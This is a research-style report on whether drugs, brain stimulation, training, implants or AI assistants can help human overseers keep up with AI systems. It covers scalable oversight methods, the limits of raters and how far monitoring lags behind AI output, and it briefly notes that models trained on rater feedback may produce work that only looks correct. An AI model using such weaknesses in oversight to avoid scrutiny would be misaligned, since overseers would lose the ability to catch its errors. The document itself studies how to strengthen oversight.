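# Can augmented human overseers keep pace with the AI systems they supervise?

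## What human overseers do and how their augmentation is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work people do to train, test, monitor and approve AI systems. An overseer is anyone whose judgement counts in that work, such as a contractor who marks the better of two chatbot answers, an engineer who reads AI-written code before it enters a product, or an outside expert who checks a company's argument that its model is safe. Researchers usually call overseers "raters" in studies where people label items one by one. Overseers are falling behind because AI systems produce more work than people can read, and a growing share of it is work that overseers could not have done themselves and cannot easily check.

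One proposed remedy is to improve, or augment, the overseer. Augmentation includes stimulant drugs, brain implants, genetic selection, training, decision aids, and AI assistants that point out flaws in another AI's output. Comparing these methods takes care, because an overseer can get more answers right overall and still catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

### Where human judgement enters

People shape a model's behaviour long before the public uses it. They choose and label the data it learns from. Raters then see two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the developer trains the model towards the kind of answer that raters pick. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on the method, points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one shown, so both may be wrong. Developers also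 have AI models make some of these comparisons, but the share made by AI for the latest models is unknown.

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists three more jobs for people after training: auditing a model for worrying tendencies before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents. Monitoring matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, for instance by running code or sending email. Software usually checks an agent's actions first, but AISI expects in its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, that any costly step taken in response to an automatic alarm will eventually need a person to confirm it.

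Someone also has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release or keep using. Companies write the argument that it is, and sometimes ask outsiders to judge that argument. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part about models automating AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

Mistakes matter more in some of these jobs than in others. A few careless comparisons among many thousands mostly average out, but when raters share a mistake, training rewards the model for it. An auditor who misses a dangerous tendency may not get another chance to find it before release.

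### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods that aim to keep supervision reliable when the supervised system is more capable than its supervisor. The term's meaning has shifted over time, and Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compare two definitions in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues used it to mean making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight in training. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues used it to mean supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. More human hours would ease the first problem but not necessarily the second, where supervisors lack skill. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer the term "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean covering a large number of inputs.

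When an output runs to thousands of lines, an unaided reviewer has to sample it and will miss errors in the parts left unread. When the output is expert work, even reading all of it may not help. AISI gives the example of raters who judge a model's code but cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. They can only reward what looks right, so training on their ratings may produce work that looks good without being good. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this limits the use of human feedback in AI safety research. Where a task has no clear test of success and is hard for people to supervise, human approval does not indicate correctness, so direct training on human feedback is not enough.

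The usual strategy is to replace a question people cannot judge with one they can. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments. Recursive reward modelling builds a hierarchy of AI evaluators that ultimately rests on human judgement. Process reward models score each step of reasoning, which gives the supervisor more places to spot an error. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature to rank the three for agents in real use. Results in mathematics favour step-by-step scoring, but each step there has a checkable answer, which open-ended work often lacks. All three methods still depend on a person, whom augmentation is meant to help.

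### Five bottlenecks

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), a paper from AISI, name five bottlenecks in human supervision:

- Biased and context-sensitive judgement. People's ratings shift with things that should not matter. In a related workshop paper, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, the same group mentions irrelevant alternatives that change which of two options people prefer, anchoring (an earlier number drags a later estimate towards it) and satisficing (people stop searching once something seems good enough).
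- Plural and contested values. Raters differ, within and across cultures, over what a good answer is, and the disagreement need not be anyone's mistake.
- Limited attention and throughput. People tire and can only read so much. AISI worries about auditors whose stream of cases is nearly all harmless, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare bad one.
- Limited counterfactual reasoning. To judge an action, an overseer often has to work out what would have happened otherwise, and there are limits to how well people can do this.
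- Expertise-limited verification. An overseer cannot check work that lies beyond their own knowledge.

Augmentation does not affect all five equally. It cannot settle contested values, because two sharper, better-informed raters can still want different things from an AI system. Bias and lack of expertise mostly affect the quality of judgement, meaning how good a single decision is when the overseer gives it proper attention. Throughput is the number of decisions the overseer can make. An aid that makes reviewers more accurate but doubles their reading time improves quality and reduces throughput.

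Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before its content exceeds what experts can understand. They studied public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate on changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detected AI use, the same share as before. Together, the code and comment figures suggest that reviewers write about as many comments per contributor as before, or somewhat more, but spread them over nearly three times as much code. This estimate is rough because the code figure is a median over contributors, while the comment figures pool all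 reviewed changes. Comments are also only a proxy for attention, and Bodkin and colleagues call the decline suggestive.

The increase is larger inside the AI companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but the amount of code is what matters for a reviewer. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

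### Changing the person or changing what the person works with

Some augmentations change the overseer. These include drugs, brain stimulation, implants, mental training, and the selection of embryos or job applicants. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats overseers' knowledge, skills, motivation and behaviour as a separate element called "human factors".

Other augmentations change what the overseer works with, not the overseer. The main kind is assistance, in which an AI shows the overseer evidence, arguments, critiques or a suggested answer before the overseer decides. A related method, hybridization, changes which items reach the overseer. A program sends each item to either the human or the AI, usually based on how confident the AI is, and uses the answer it gets back.

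The two routes go wrong differently. A drug or a training course does not expose the rater to an AI's opinion, so whatever it adds is independent of the AI. An AI assistant can give the rater far more knowledge than any drug could, but it may well be the same kind of model as the system under supervision, or even the same model, so it can also pass on the mistake the rater is there to catch.

### The standardised mean difference

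Studies that change the person usually report a standardised mean difference. Researchers treat one group, leave another untreated or give it a placebo, test both, and divide the gap between the averages by the spread of scores between people (the standard deviation):

standardised mean difference = (treated average − untreated average) ÷ standard deviation

The division makes it possible to compare studies that used different tests. By convention, 0.2 counts as small.

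If scores are normally distributed, a gain of 0.12 standard deviations moves an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. A randomly chosen treated person would beat a randomly chosen untreated one about 53% of the time. If raters averaged 75% accuracy on an oversight task, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the same gain would raise their average by 0.12 × 8 = 0.96 points, to about 76%.

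Even one point may be too high. That estimate assumes that a gain on, say, a memory test carries over in full to judging AI outputs, and that the 8-point spread reflects real differences in skill. If a rater with a true accuracy of 75% judges only 30 items, their score will vary by about 8 points through luck alone. If most of the spread is luck, multiplying by it overstates the gain.

Another problem is that an extra right answer might come from catching an AI error the rater would otherwise have missed, or from an item on which the AI was right anyway. Careful statistics on the treated group can't fix this.

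### Opportunity, risk and the oracle

A human and an AI show complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a pooled analysis of 106 studies in which human-AI combinations did not meet this standard on average.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, set out the arithmetic. On every item the human is right or wrong and the AI is right or wrong, which makes four possible outcomes. The two in which they differ have names:

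- opportunity = P(human right and AI wrong), the share of items on which the human's answer would correct an AI error;
- risk = P(human wrong and AI right), the share on which the human's answer would replace a correct one.

Now imagine an oracle that always picks the right source whenever at least one of them is right. Nobody can build it, but it gives a ceiling:

- oracle accuracy = P(AI right) + opportunity;
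- oracle's gain over the better single source = the smaller of opportunity and risk.

The oracle beats the AI alone by the opportunity and the human alone by the risk. Its gain over the better of the two is therefore the smaller of these amounts, which is the gain formula. A real hybrid does worse because, compared with the AI alone, it gains only on the opportunity items it sends to the human and loses on any risk items it sends there.

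The opportunity depends on how much the human's and the AI's errors overlap, as well as on how accurate each is. Assistance can change that overlap. Suppose a human and an AI are each right 70% of the time. The opportunity is zero if they fail on exactly the same items, 21% if their errors are independent, and 30% if they never fail together. On the safety tasks that Shi and colleagues assembled, it was about 13% of all items.

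To detect this, Shi and colleagues measure human accuracy separately on items the AI gets right and items it gets wrong. The opportunity is the AI's error rate multiplied by human accuracy on the items it gets wrong.

### An example with 100 items

An AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions about whether an output is safe and gets 70 right. One group of raters answers the same questions without help, and another answers them with an AI assistant.

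| | Right where AI is right (of 70) | Right where AI is wrong (of 30) | Right in total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided raters | 50 | 12 | 62 |
| Assisted raters | 59 | 6 | 65 |

The assistant works by the usual measure, raising raters' overall accuracy from 62% to 65%, but raters now catch only 6 of the AI's errors, down from 12. Their accuracy rises from 71% to 84% where the AI is right and falls from 40% to 20% where it is wrong. The risk falls from 20 items to 11, which is a benefit, but the opportunity halves, which lowers the oracle's ceiling from 82 to 76.

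The three-point rise, from 62 to 65, is useful if the raters' answer is final and nobody may use the AI's answer on its own. If the AI's answer is available and only accuracy matters, using it without the raters is better, at 70. The reason to have raters here is to catch the AI's errors, and the assistant has halved the number they catch. This is worse still if their answers go into training, because they now endorse 24 of the AI's wrong answers instead of 18.

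These numbers are invented, but Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in one of their comparisons. Human accuracy rose by two points overall but fell by about fourteen on the items the AI got wrong.

### Over-reliance

The most likely cause of such a pattern is over-reliance, in which a person follows an AI's wrong advice when their unaided judgement would have been right. The opposite failure, under-reliance, is rejecting correct advice.

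Researchers measure people's reliance on AI advice in several ways, some of which don't separate good reliance from bad. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "switch fraction", which is how often people change their first answer to match the AI's. Whether a high switch fraction is good depends on how often the AI is right on those items, so the figure needs to be split by the quality of the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter method, in which the rater answers, sees the advice, and answers again. Changing a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice counts as over-reliance, and changing a wrong answer to a right one after correct advice counts as correct reliance.

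Making people commit to an answer before they see the advice can itself reduce over-reliance, as Jain and colleagues note, so this method may improve the behaviour it measures. Comparing separate groups, as in the example, avoids the problem but shows only the net change. The fall from 12 catches to 6 could mean that the assistant led raters to abandon six right answers, or that it led them to abandon nine and helped them find three new ones.

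### Three tests

Three tests, then, apply to every form of augmentation, from stimulants to AI debate.

1. How large is the gain? A standardised difference needs converting into something like points of accuracy on an oversight task, and for assistance the comparison should include the AI working alone.

2. Does the gain hold where the AI is wrong? An augmentation that only helps people to agree with a correct AI adds little to oversight, whatever it does for their average.

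3. Does the gain grow as AI improves? The opportunity can never exceed the AI's error rate. If the AI in the example came to err on 10 items instead of 30, raters who still caught 40% of its errors would catch 4, and the remaining errors would probably be the harder ones to see. Volume pushes the other way. If output also grew eightfold, there would be 80 errors to find where there used to be 30, and an eighth of the time for each item. A drug worth one point of accuracy is still worth about one point when the next model comes out, while the capability gap between overseer and system has widened. An AI assistant could improve along with the systems it helps to supervise, but its mistakes could also become harder for a rater to recognise.

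## Stimulant drugs, brain stimulation and mental training

Stimulant pills, weak electric currents through the scalp and computerised memory exercises already exist, so an AI company could in principle try them on its overseers next month. Researchers have tested them on thousands of healthy adults, but the tests mostly measured memory, attention and reasoning, not the ability to judge an AI's output. Applying the results to oversight therefore takes some guesswork.

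### Stimulants in rested people

Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (best known as Ritalin) and amphetamine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil for narcolepsy. Healthy students and employees take them too, hoping to work better. In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) pooled 47 studies of healthy adults who were not short of sleep, with a separate meta-analysis for each drug. They report effects as standardised mean differences, which are fractions of the usual spread of scores between people.

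Modafinil raised performance by 0.12 overall (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.21). The largest gain was 0.28 for updating (replacing what one holds in mind as new information comes in), but only five studies tested it, and the figure was sensitive to leaving out single results. For sustained attention, probably the ability a monitor most needs, Roberts and colleagues estimated an effect of −0.13, with an interval that included both a modest benefit and a sizeable harm. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019), a meta-analysis of 19 trials, reports an overall effect of 0.10 (0.05 to 0.15), with no significant difference between doses of 100 and 200 milligrams. The two reviews probably share many trials, so they do not independently confirm each other, but neither gives reason to expect a large effect.

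Methylphenidate did somewhat better, with an overall effect of 0.21 (0.09 to 0.32). The gain came from recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42) and inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response (0.27). The estimates for updating, selective attention and task switching were all close to zero. The interval printed in the paper for sustained attention is wrong, but the test statistic implies roughly 0.19 to 0.65.

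The estimate for d-amphetamine was also 0.21, but with an interval from −0.06 to 0.47. Roberts and colleagues report this as no evidence of an effect, which is fair, but the result does not show that the drug has no effect.

These figures may be slightly inflated. *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (Ilieva, Hook and Farah, 2015) pooled 48 studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine and found signs of publication bias in the results for working memory and for memory after a delay. Roberts and colleagues found no such signs for modafinil or methylphenidate. Ilieva and her co-authors concluded that the drugs they studied probably have a modest effect on cognition in healthy people, who may take them more for energy and motivation.

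Results from single trials are similarly mixed. Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, tested 48 rested men, each once on placebo and once on methylphenidate, modafinil or caffeine. On methylphenidate, the men remembered about 21 of 72 words the next day, against 14 on placebo. Caffeine shortened reaction times in a test of sustained attention. Modafinil made no significant difference on any test, and none of the three drugs improved logical reasoning. *Acute Effects of Modafinil on Brain Resting State Networks*, however, reports that 100 milligrams of modafinil improved reasoning in a trial with 26 people, raising scores on a hard test of visual patterns. Both samples are small, so the pooled figures deserve more weight than either trial.

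### Hard problems

Many of these tests ask people to press a key when a light appears or to remember a list. But a reviewer with thousands of lines of code has to keep track of many parts, work out how they affect one another and decide where to look next. Among the drug trials, *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to this kind of work. It used the knapsack problem, in which participants see 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and try to pack the most valuable set that stays under a weight limit. Twelve items allow 4,096 selections, which is too many to try one by one, so people need a method.

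Forty volunteers aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions at least a week apart. In each session they took an identical-looking capsule containing 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine (d-amphetamine), 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. Every volunteer received all four, in varying order, and neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was which. Ninety minutes later they attempted eight knapsack problems twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt. The screen kept a running total of weight and value, which removed most of the arithmetic.

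The volunteers solved about half the problems, and the drugs did not significantly change that share. The drugs slightly but significantly reduced the value of the knapsacks people ended up with. People also worked harder. Methylphenidate added about 29 seconds and 6 moves of items in or out of the knapsack per attempt, and dextroamphetamine added about 19 seconds and 7 moves. Modafinil's increases were smaller and not significant. On methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones on placebo.

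Bowman and colleagues found that the quality of effort, measured as the average value gained per move, fell on all three drugs by about as much as if the problems had been 1.5 steps harder on a scale from 0 to 4. On the drugs, the volunteers' first full knapsacks had fewer items in common with the best solution. This suggests that people started less systematically and then shuffled items around for longer, which helps explain the drop.

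People who gained more value per move than average on placebo tended to fall below average on each drug, and vice versa. The correlation between placebo and drug was −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for dextroamphetamine. Luck would weaken the correlation between someone's results on two days, but it would not make it negative. If the reversal is real, it is a problem for oversight, since companies presumably give the hardest reviews to their best people. The pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because it comes from forty volunteers and because people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, which is odd for two drugs that act on the brain in similar ways.

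The volunteers also took a standard battery of simple cognitive tests. Neither their scores nor the drugs' effects on those scores predicted how the drugs affected their performance on the knapsack task. This weakens the case for treating 0.12 or 0.21 as a forecast of better reviewing, because much of the evidence behind those figures comes from similarly simple tests.

Reviewing differs from solving a knapsack problem because a reviewer mostly checks someone else's solution, which can be much easier than finding one. The two tasks are probably most alike when the reviewer is searching a large body of code for a hidden flaw, and least alike when making a quick choice between two chatbot answers.

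Chess offers some evidence that stimulants can help. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (2017), 39 male players took each of these drugs and a placebo on different days and played 15-minute games against a computer program. On the drugs they took longer over their moves and lost games by running out of time, according to IBTimes UK's *Chess players on cognitive-enhancing drugs win more matches*. A significant improvement appeared once the researchers corrected for those losses. Stimulants slowed people down in both experiments. The extra time did not help the knapsack packers, though it seems to have helped the chess players. In oversight, slower work is a problem even when it is better, because reviewers already have more output than they can read.

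### Electrical stimulation

The most common kind of electrical stimulation in this research is transcranial direct current stimulation. Researchers fix electrodes to the scalp, usually over the front of the brain, and run a current of one or two milliamps between them for 10 to 30 minutes. They often do this while people practise a mental task, hoping the current will make the gains from practice last longer.

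The newest pooled estimate comes from *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 23 trials in healthy adults. All participants did the training, but some received a real current and the rest a sham one. The real current had a pooled effect of 0.19 on working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information over a few seconds. The effect was 0.42 on tasks people had practised and 0.13 on working-memory tests they had not, though the interval for the second estimate (−0.04 to 0.30) includes zero. The difference between the two effects was not quite significant, so it remains possible that the benefit spreads to unpractised tasks. The reviewers rated only one of the 40 sets of results they checked as having a low risk of bias.

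Other kinds of stimulation look similar or slightly better. *A meta-analysis showing improved cognitive performance in healthy young adults* (Lee, Lee and Kang, 2023) found small benefits from alternating current stimulation across 56 studies. *Sorting the mind* (Liu and Li, 2026) pooled trials that stimulated a nerve through the skin of the ear. It found an overall effect size of 0.41, which is high for this field, but the effect size for working memory and attention was 0.19.

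### Working-memory training

Memory training mostly improves performance on tests that resemble the exercises. Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene (2024), in *Can we enhance working memory?*, pooled studies in which healthy adults did an average of about 20 sessions of computer exercises. Trained people outperformed untrained ones on tests very similar to the exercises, with a very large effect size of 1.14. The effect was 0.18 on other tests of working memory and, across 33 comparisons with 2,729 participants, 0.007 on fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. More hours of training did not increase the working-memory gain.

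A newer meta-analysis, *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), has slightly more encouraging results. It found a gain of 0.15 across 55 studies that trained people on one type of working-memory task and tested them on another. Exercises in updating also improved abilities outside working memory, such as processing speed, mathematics and intelligence, by 0.12, while exercises in plain remembering improved them by 0.01. Part of the disagreement with Rodas and colleagues may come from the samples, because Fu and colleagues included children, who seemed to benefit more within working memory. Even if the 0.12 figure is right, the gain is no larger than modafinil's and takes weeks of exercises.

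*There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* concludes that general perceptual or cognitive training does not improve sports performance. But the huge gain on near-copies of the exercises suggests that overseers should practise on the outputs they will have to judge. An hour of fact-checking probably helps a fact-checker more than an hour of memory games.

### Tired overseers

The results so far are for people who had slept, but human overseers may not always be rested. If an AI agent sets off an alarm at four in the morning, somebody has to decide whether to stop the agent.

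Here the effects are much larger. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven trials in military personnel who had slept too little or not at all. Compared with placebo, caffeine improved vilgilance and reactions by 0.73 (0.50 to 0.96), complex thinking by 0.54 (0.16 to 0.93) and military tasks such as shooting and obstacle courses by 0.45 (0.19 to 0.71). On the military tasks, it mainly made people faster and did less for their precision, which is closer to what an overseer needs.

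Two of the trials took place during the US Navy SEALs' "Hell Week", after about 72 hours without sleep. Another two had the same number of men, the same average age and almost the same dosing schedule, so they may have tested the same soldiers. *Comparison of effects of modafinil and caffeine on fatigue-vulnerable and fatigue-resistant aircrew* (Wingelaar-Jagt, Wingelaar and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial most like a night shift at a desk. In this Dutch trial, 32 air force employees worked a normal day, took 300 milligrams of caffeine, 200 milligrams of modafinil or a placebo at midnight, and then did vigilance tests. The 0.73 includes its caffeine results, and the vigilance results hardly varied between trials.

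Modafinil also keeps sleep-deprived people awake and improves their thinking to some extent, according to an earlier review that Repantis and colleagues cite. How much it helps varies from person to person, and Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2025) found that these differences are stable in *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*. A company therefore could not assume that a drug that helped one night monitor would help another.

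All of these gains restore performance lost to tiredness. The trials compared tired people on caffeine with tired people on placebo, and a monitor who recovers most of the performance lost to a sleepless night is still no better than a rested colleague. *Sleep deprivation*, a review of the effects of sleep loss and its remedies, cites evidence that after more than three nights of short sleep, caffeine can leave people sleepier and less attentive than a placebo would. Caffeine late in the day also disturbs the next night's sleep.

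For a permanent monitoring team, then, work schedules probably matter more than caffeine. Sleep removes the cause of fatigue. Shorter shifts address a separate problem, which is that people watching for rare events tend to miss more of them as the hours pass, even when they have slept well. AISI's auditor is in this position because nearly all of the cases are harmless. Shorter shifts require more staff, and the caffeine trials can't show how much each extra person would improve vigilance.

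### Points of accuracy

The table converts the main effects into points of rater accuracy, using the earlier method and a standard deviation of 8 points. The knapsack trial and the training studies suggest that laboratory gains won't fully carry over to judging AI outputs, so for rested people these numbers are closer to upper limits than to forecasts.

| Augmentation | Measured on | Standardised difference | Points of accuracy |
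|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil, rested | All tests | 0.10 to 0.12 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Modafinil, rested | Memory updating | 0.28 | 2.2 |
| Methylphenidate, rested | All tests | 0.21 | 1.7 |
| Methylphenidate, rested | Sustained attention | 0.42 | 3.4 |
| d-Amphetamine, rested | All tests | 0.21 (not significant) | 1.7 |
| Direct current added to training | Unpractised memory tests | 0.13 (not significant) | 1.0 |
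| Working-memory training | Other working-memory tests | 0.15 to 0.18 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Working-memory training | Fluid intelligence | 0.007 (not significant) | under 0.1 |
| Caffeine, short of sleep | Vigilance | 0.73 | 5.8 |
| Caffeine, short of sleep | Complex thinking | 0.54 | 4.3 |

### Do small gains add up?

One reply is that even a one-point gain in accuracy is worthwhile when there are enough overseers. If raters make a million comparisons and their accuracy rises from 75% to 76%, 10,000 fewer wrong labels go into training. Modafinil is also cheap compared with a rater's wages.

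Careless errors in a large set of comparisons mostly average out anyway, and taking the majority verdict of several raters removes them better than a stimulant does. If three raters are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. Giving all three modafinil raises that to about 85%. Real raters share some of their errors, but unless they share nearly all of them, adding two raters still helps more than giving one rater modafinil.

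The case for drugs is strongest where expertise is scarce. If only a handful of people can judge whether a safety argument holds up, a company can't hire two more for each of them, so it might reasonably want to get as much as it can from the ones it has. But any gains would come from only a few people, their work is the kind most similar to the knapsack problems, and they are high performers, whom the drugs may make worse.

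Side effects matter more over a career than in a trial. Repantis and colleagues saw no serious problems, but their volunteers took one dose of one drug. Ilieva and colleagues found only one study of repeated dosing and excluded it. When a study gave doses over several days, Roberts and colleagues used only the first day's data. The pooled results therefore provide very little evidence about a rater who takes a pill every working day for a year. *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement*, a review of smart-drug misuse, warns that too much dopamine, the brain chemical that these drugs raise, can cause impulsive behaviour, paranoid ideas and poorer mental control. Bowman and colleagues excluded volunteers with high blood pressure, heart conditions, glaucoma or a history of psychiatric illness, which some overseers will have.

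A drug leaves the rater's judgement independent of the AI, so there is no obvious reason for its benefit to vanish on the items the AI gets wrong, but the benefit there is very small. In the earlier example, the AI got 30 of 100 items wrong and unaided raters caught 12 of those errors. If a drug raised accuracy by one percentage point on every kind of item, raters would catch 12.3. If the next model got only 10 of 100 items wrong, the same improvement would add 0.1 to the number of errors caught.

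A company also cannot keep up with improving models by giving its overseers higher doses or longer training. Trials found no significant difference between the effects of 100 and 200 milligrams of modafinil, and longer memory training improved working memory no more than shorter training did.

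## Brain implants and genetic selection

A brain implant would connect the brain to a computer, and genetic selection would determine which embryo becomes a person. Both could in theory raise ability much more than modafinil does. But so far implants have only restored abilities that patients had lost, and genetic selection takes decades to have an effect.

### What implants do today

A brain-computer interface records brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine. The most accurate ones use electrodes implanted in the cortex, usually in the areas that control movement. When a paralysed person tries to move a finger or say a word, neurons there still fire even though the muscles no longer respond, and software learns which pattern of firing goes with which movement or sound. The device detects an action the person has already chosen, so it doesn't help them decide what to do.

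*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) documents in detail the everyday use of an implant by a 45-year-old man left paralysed and barely intelligible by motor neurone disease. He has 256 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech. Every 80 milliseconds a neural network estimates which speech sound he is attempting, and a language model then picks the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, communicating at an average of 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job.

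The newest decoder got 99.2% of the words right when the researchers asked him to repeat sentences from a screen. In everyday speech, 53% of 183,060 sentences came out exactly right at once, he corrected another 13%, and he rated 26% as mostly correct, which leaves about 8% wrong. Part of the drop comes from counting sentences instead of words, because one bad word spoils a sentence and he often ran several sentences together. Accuracy also fell somewhat at higher speed. In an earlier set of tests, he got over 99% of words right at 31 words a minute when he voiced his attempts, and 96.5% at 50 words a minute when he mouthed them silently.

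Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a system that turns attempted finger movements into typing. The faster of its two users typed 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. Paradromics, an implant company in Texas, announced in September 2026 that its first participant had used its device to speak in her own words in real time, including on a phone call with her grandchildren.

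Two older speech implants were faster than any of these, according to the 2025 review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, which also gives the ordinary speeds in the table.

| Way of communicating | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Typing implant, faster of two users | 22 |
| Typing on a phone | 36 |
| Speech implant at home (Card and colleagues) | 56 |
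| Earlier speech implant, 125,000-word vocabulary | 62 |
| Earlier speech implant, 1,024-word vocabulary | 78 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 |

For someone who can't speak, 56 words a minute is an enormous gain. For someone who can, it would be a loss.

Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer, and the rate rises when a user picks targets more quickly, more accurately or from a larger set. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, says that people without paralysis reach 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse and that one of its users passed 10 within a week. Card and colleagues' participant, who had electrodes in the speech area, reached 2.9. These figures come from different tests, so they are hard to compare. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between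 the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, an ordinary mouse scored only 4.8 to 6.4, and a device that needs no surgery scored under 0.5.

Few people have these implants. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and 26 by June, although the June figure comes from a social media post repeated in Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026). The company told investors to expect 38 users by the end of 2025 but had 19, according to ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, a tally kept by fans. Durability looks more promising. *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn et al., 2026) found that most of the arrays in 14 people kept picking up intended movements, in some cases for as long as 7.3 years.

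No trial has shown that an implant improves reasoning in a healthy person. The trials above enrolled people with paralysis and measured how well they could communicate or move a cursor. The closest evidence on thinking is probably a small 2018 experiment on patients in hospital for epileptic seizures, in which stimulation through electrodes they already had improved memory by about a third. Judging a safety argument takes much more than memory. A healthy reviewer would also have to accept the risks of surgery without a medical need for it. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) lists scarring, bleeding, infection and brain damage among those risks.

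### The bandwidth argument

Musk is building brain implants because he believes people will become obsolete unless they merge with AI. Erler and Müller point out that he doesn't explain clearly how the merger would work. The usual argument is about bandwidth, the rate at which information gets into and out of the brain. On this view, the brain is fast, but people can express its contents only by talking or typing, which are very slow by a computer's standards. With enough electrodes, thoughts could flow out directly and people could keep up with AI.

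Grant for a moment that this is true. It would still do little for an overseer, because overseers spend most of their time reading and thinking. Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes per item, nine to study it and one to enter the verdict. The reviewer gets through 6 items an hour. An interface that took the verdict instantly would raise that to 60 ÷ 9 = 6.67, a gain of 11%. More generally,

throughput gain = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/k),

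where f is the share of review time that goes on entering the answer and k is how many times faster the interface makes that step. With f at 10%, no value of k gets the gain above 1 ÷ 0.9, or 1.11. Raters who choose between two chatbot answers are in an even worse position, since a click takes about a second. If each comparison takes a minute, an instant click adds less than 2%.

The case is better for long written reviews. If half the time goes on typing, an instant interface could double throughput. But somebody who types 40 words a minute could switch to dictation at 160 and work 1.6 times as fast with no surgery at all. At 56 words a minute, the speech implant would make the same person 1.17 times as fast. (Both figures assume that the slow part of writing is the typing, which few writers would accept.)

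### How fast people think

The bandwidth argument also depends on the brain having much more information to communicate than speech can carry. Zheng and Meister (2024) dispute this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimating that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits per second, whatever the task.

They estimate how many different outcomes a person could have produced in a given time, ignoring variations that don't matter to the task. A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about 10 bits per second. How hard the typist presses each key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

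The fingers may limit how fast people type, so Zheng and Meister looked at people who study a Rubik's cube, then solve it blindfolded from memory. Identifying one arrangement among all the possible ones takes about 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for roughly 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second with hardly any movement. Memory champions reach about 5 bits per second when memorizing binary digits and 18 when memorizing playing cards. The eye takes in something like a billion bits per second, so the brain discards nearly everything it receives.

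The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. The same survey of tasks puts speech at 39 bits per second, reading at 28 to 45 and object recognition at 30 to 50, so a reviewer who mostly reads may work several times faster than 10. Other methods give lower rates. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how briefly people saw it, and estimated from their mistakes that the mental process that selects what to attend to handles only 3 or 4 bits per second. The difference between 4 and 40 hardly matters here, because widening the channel would let people keep pace with machines only if they had a hidden stream of thought thousands of times faster than speech. Meister told *Scientific American* that Musk could communicate no faster with an implant than by telephone.

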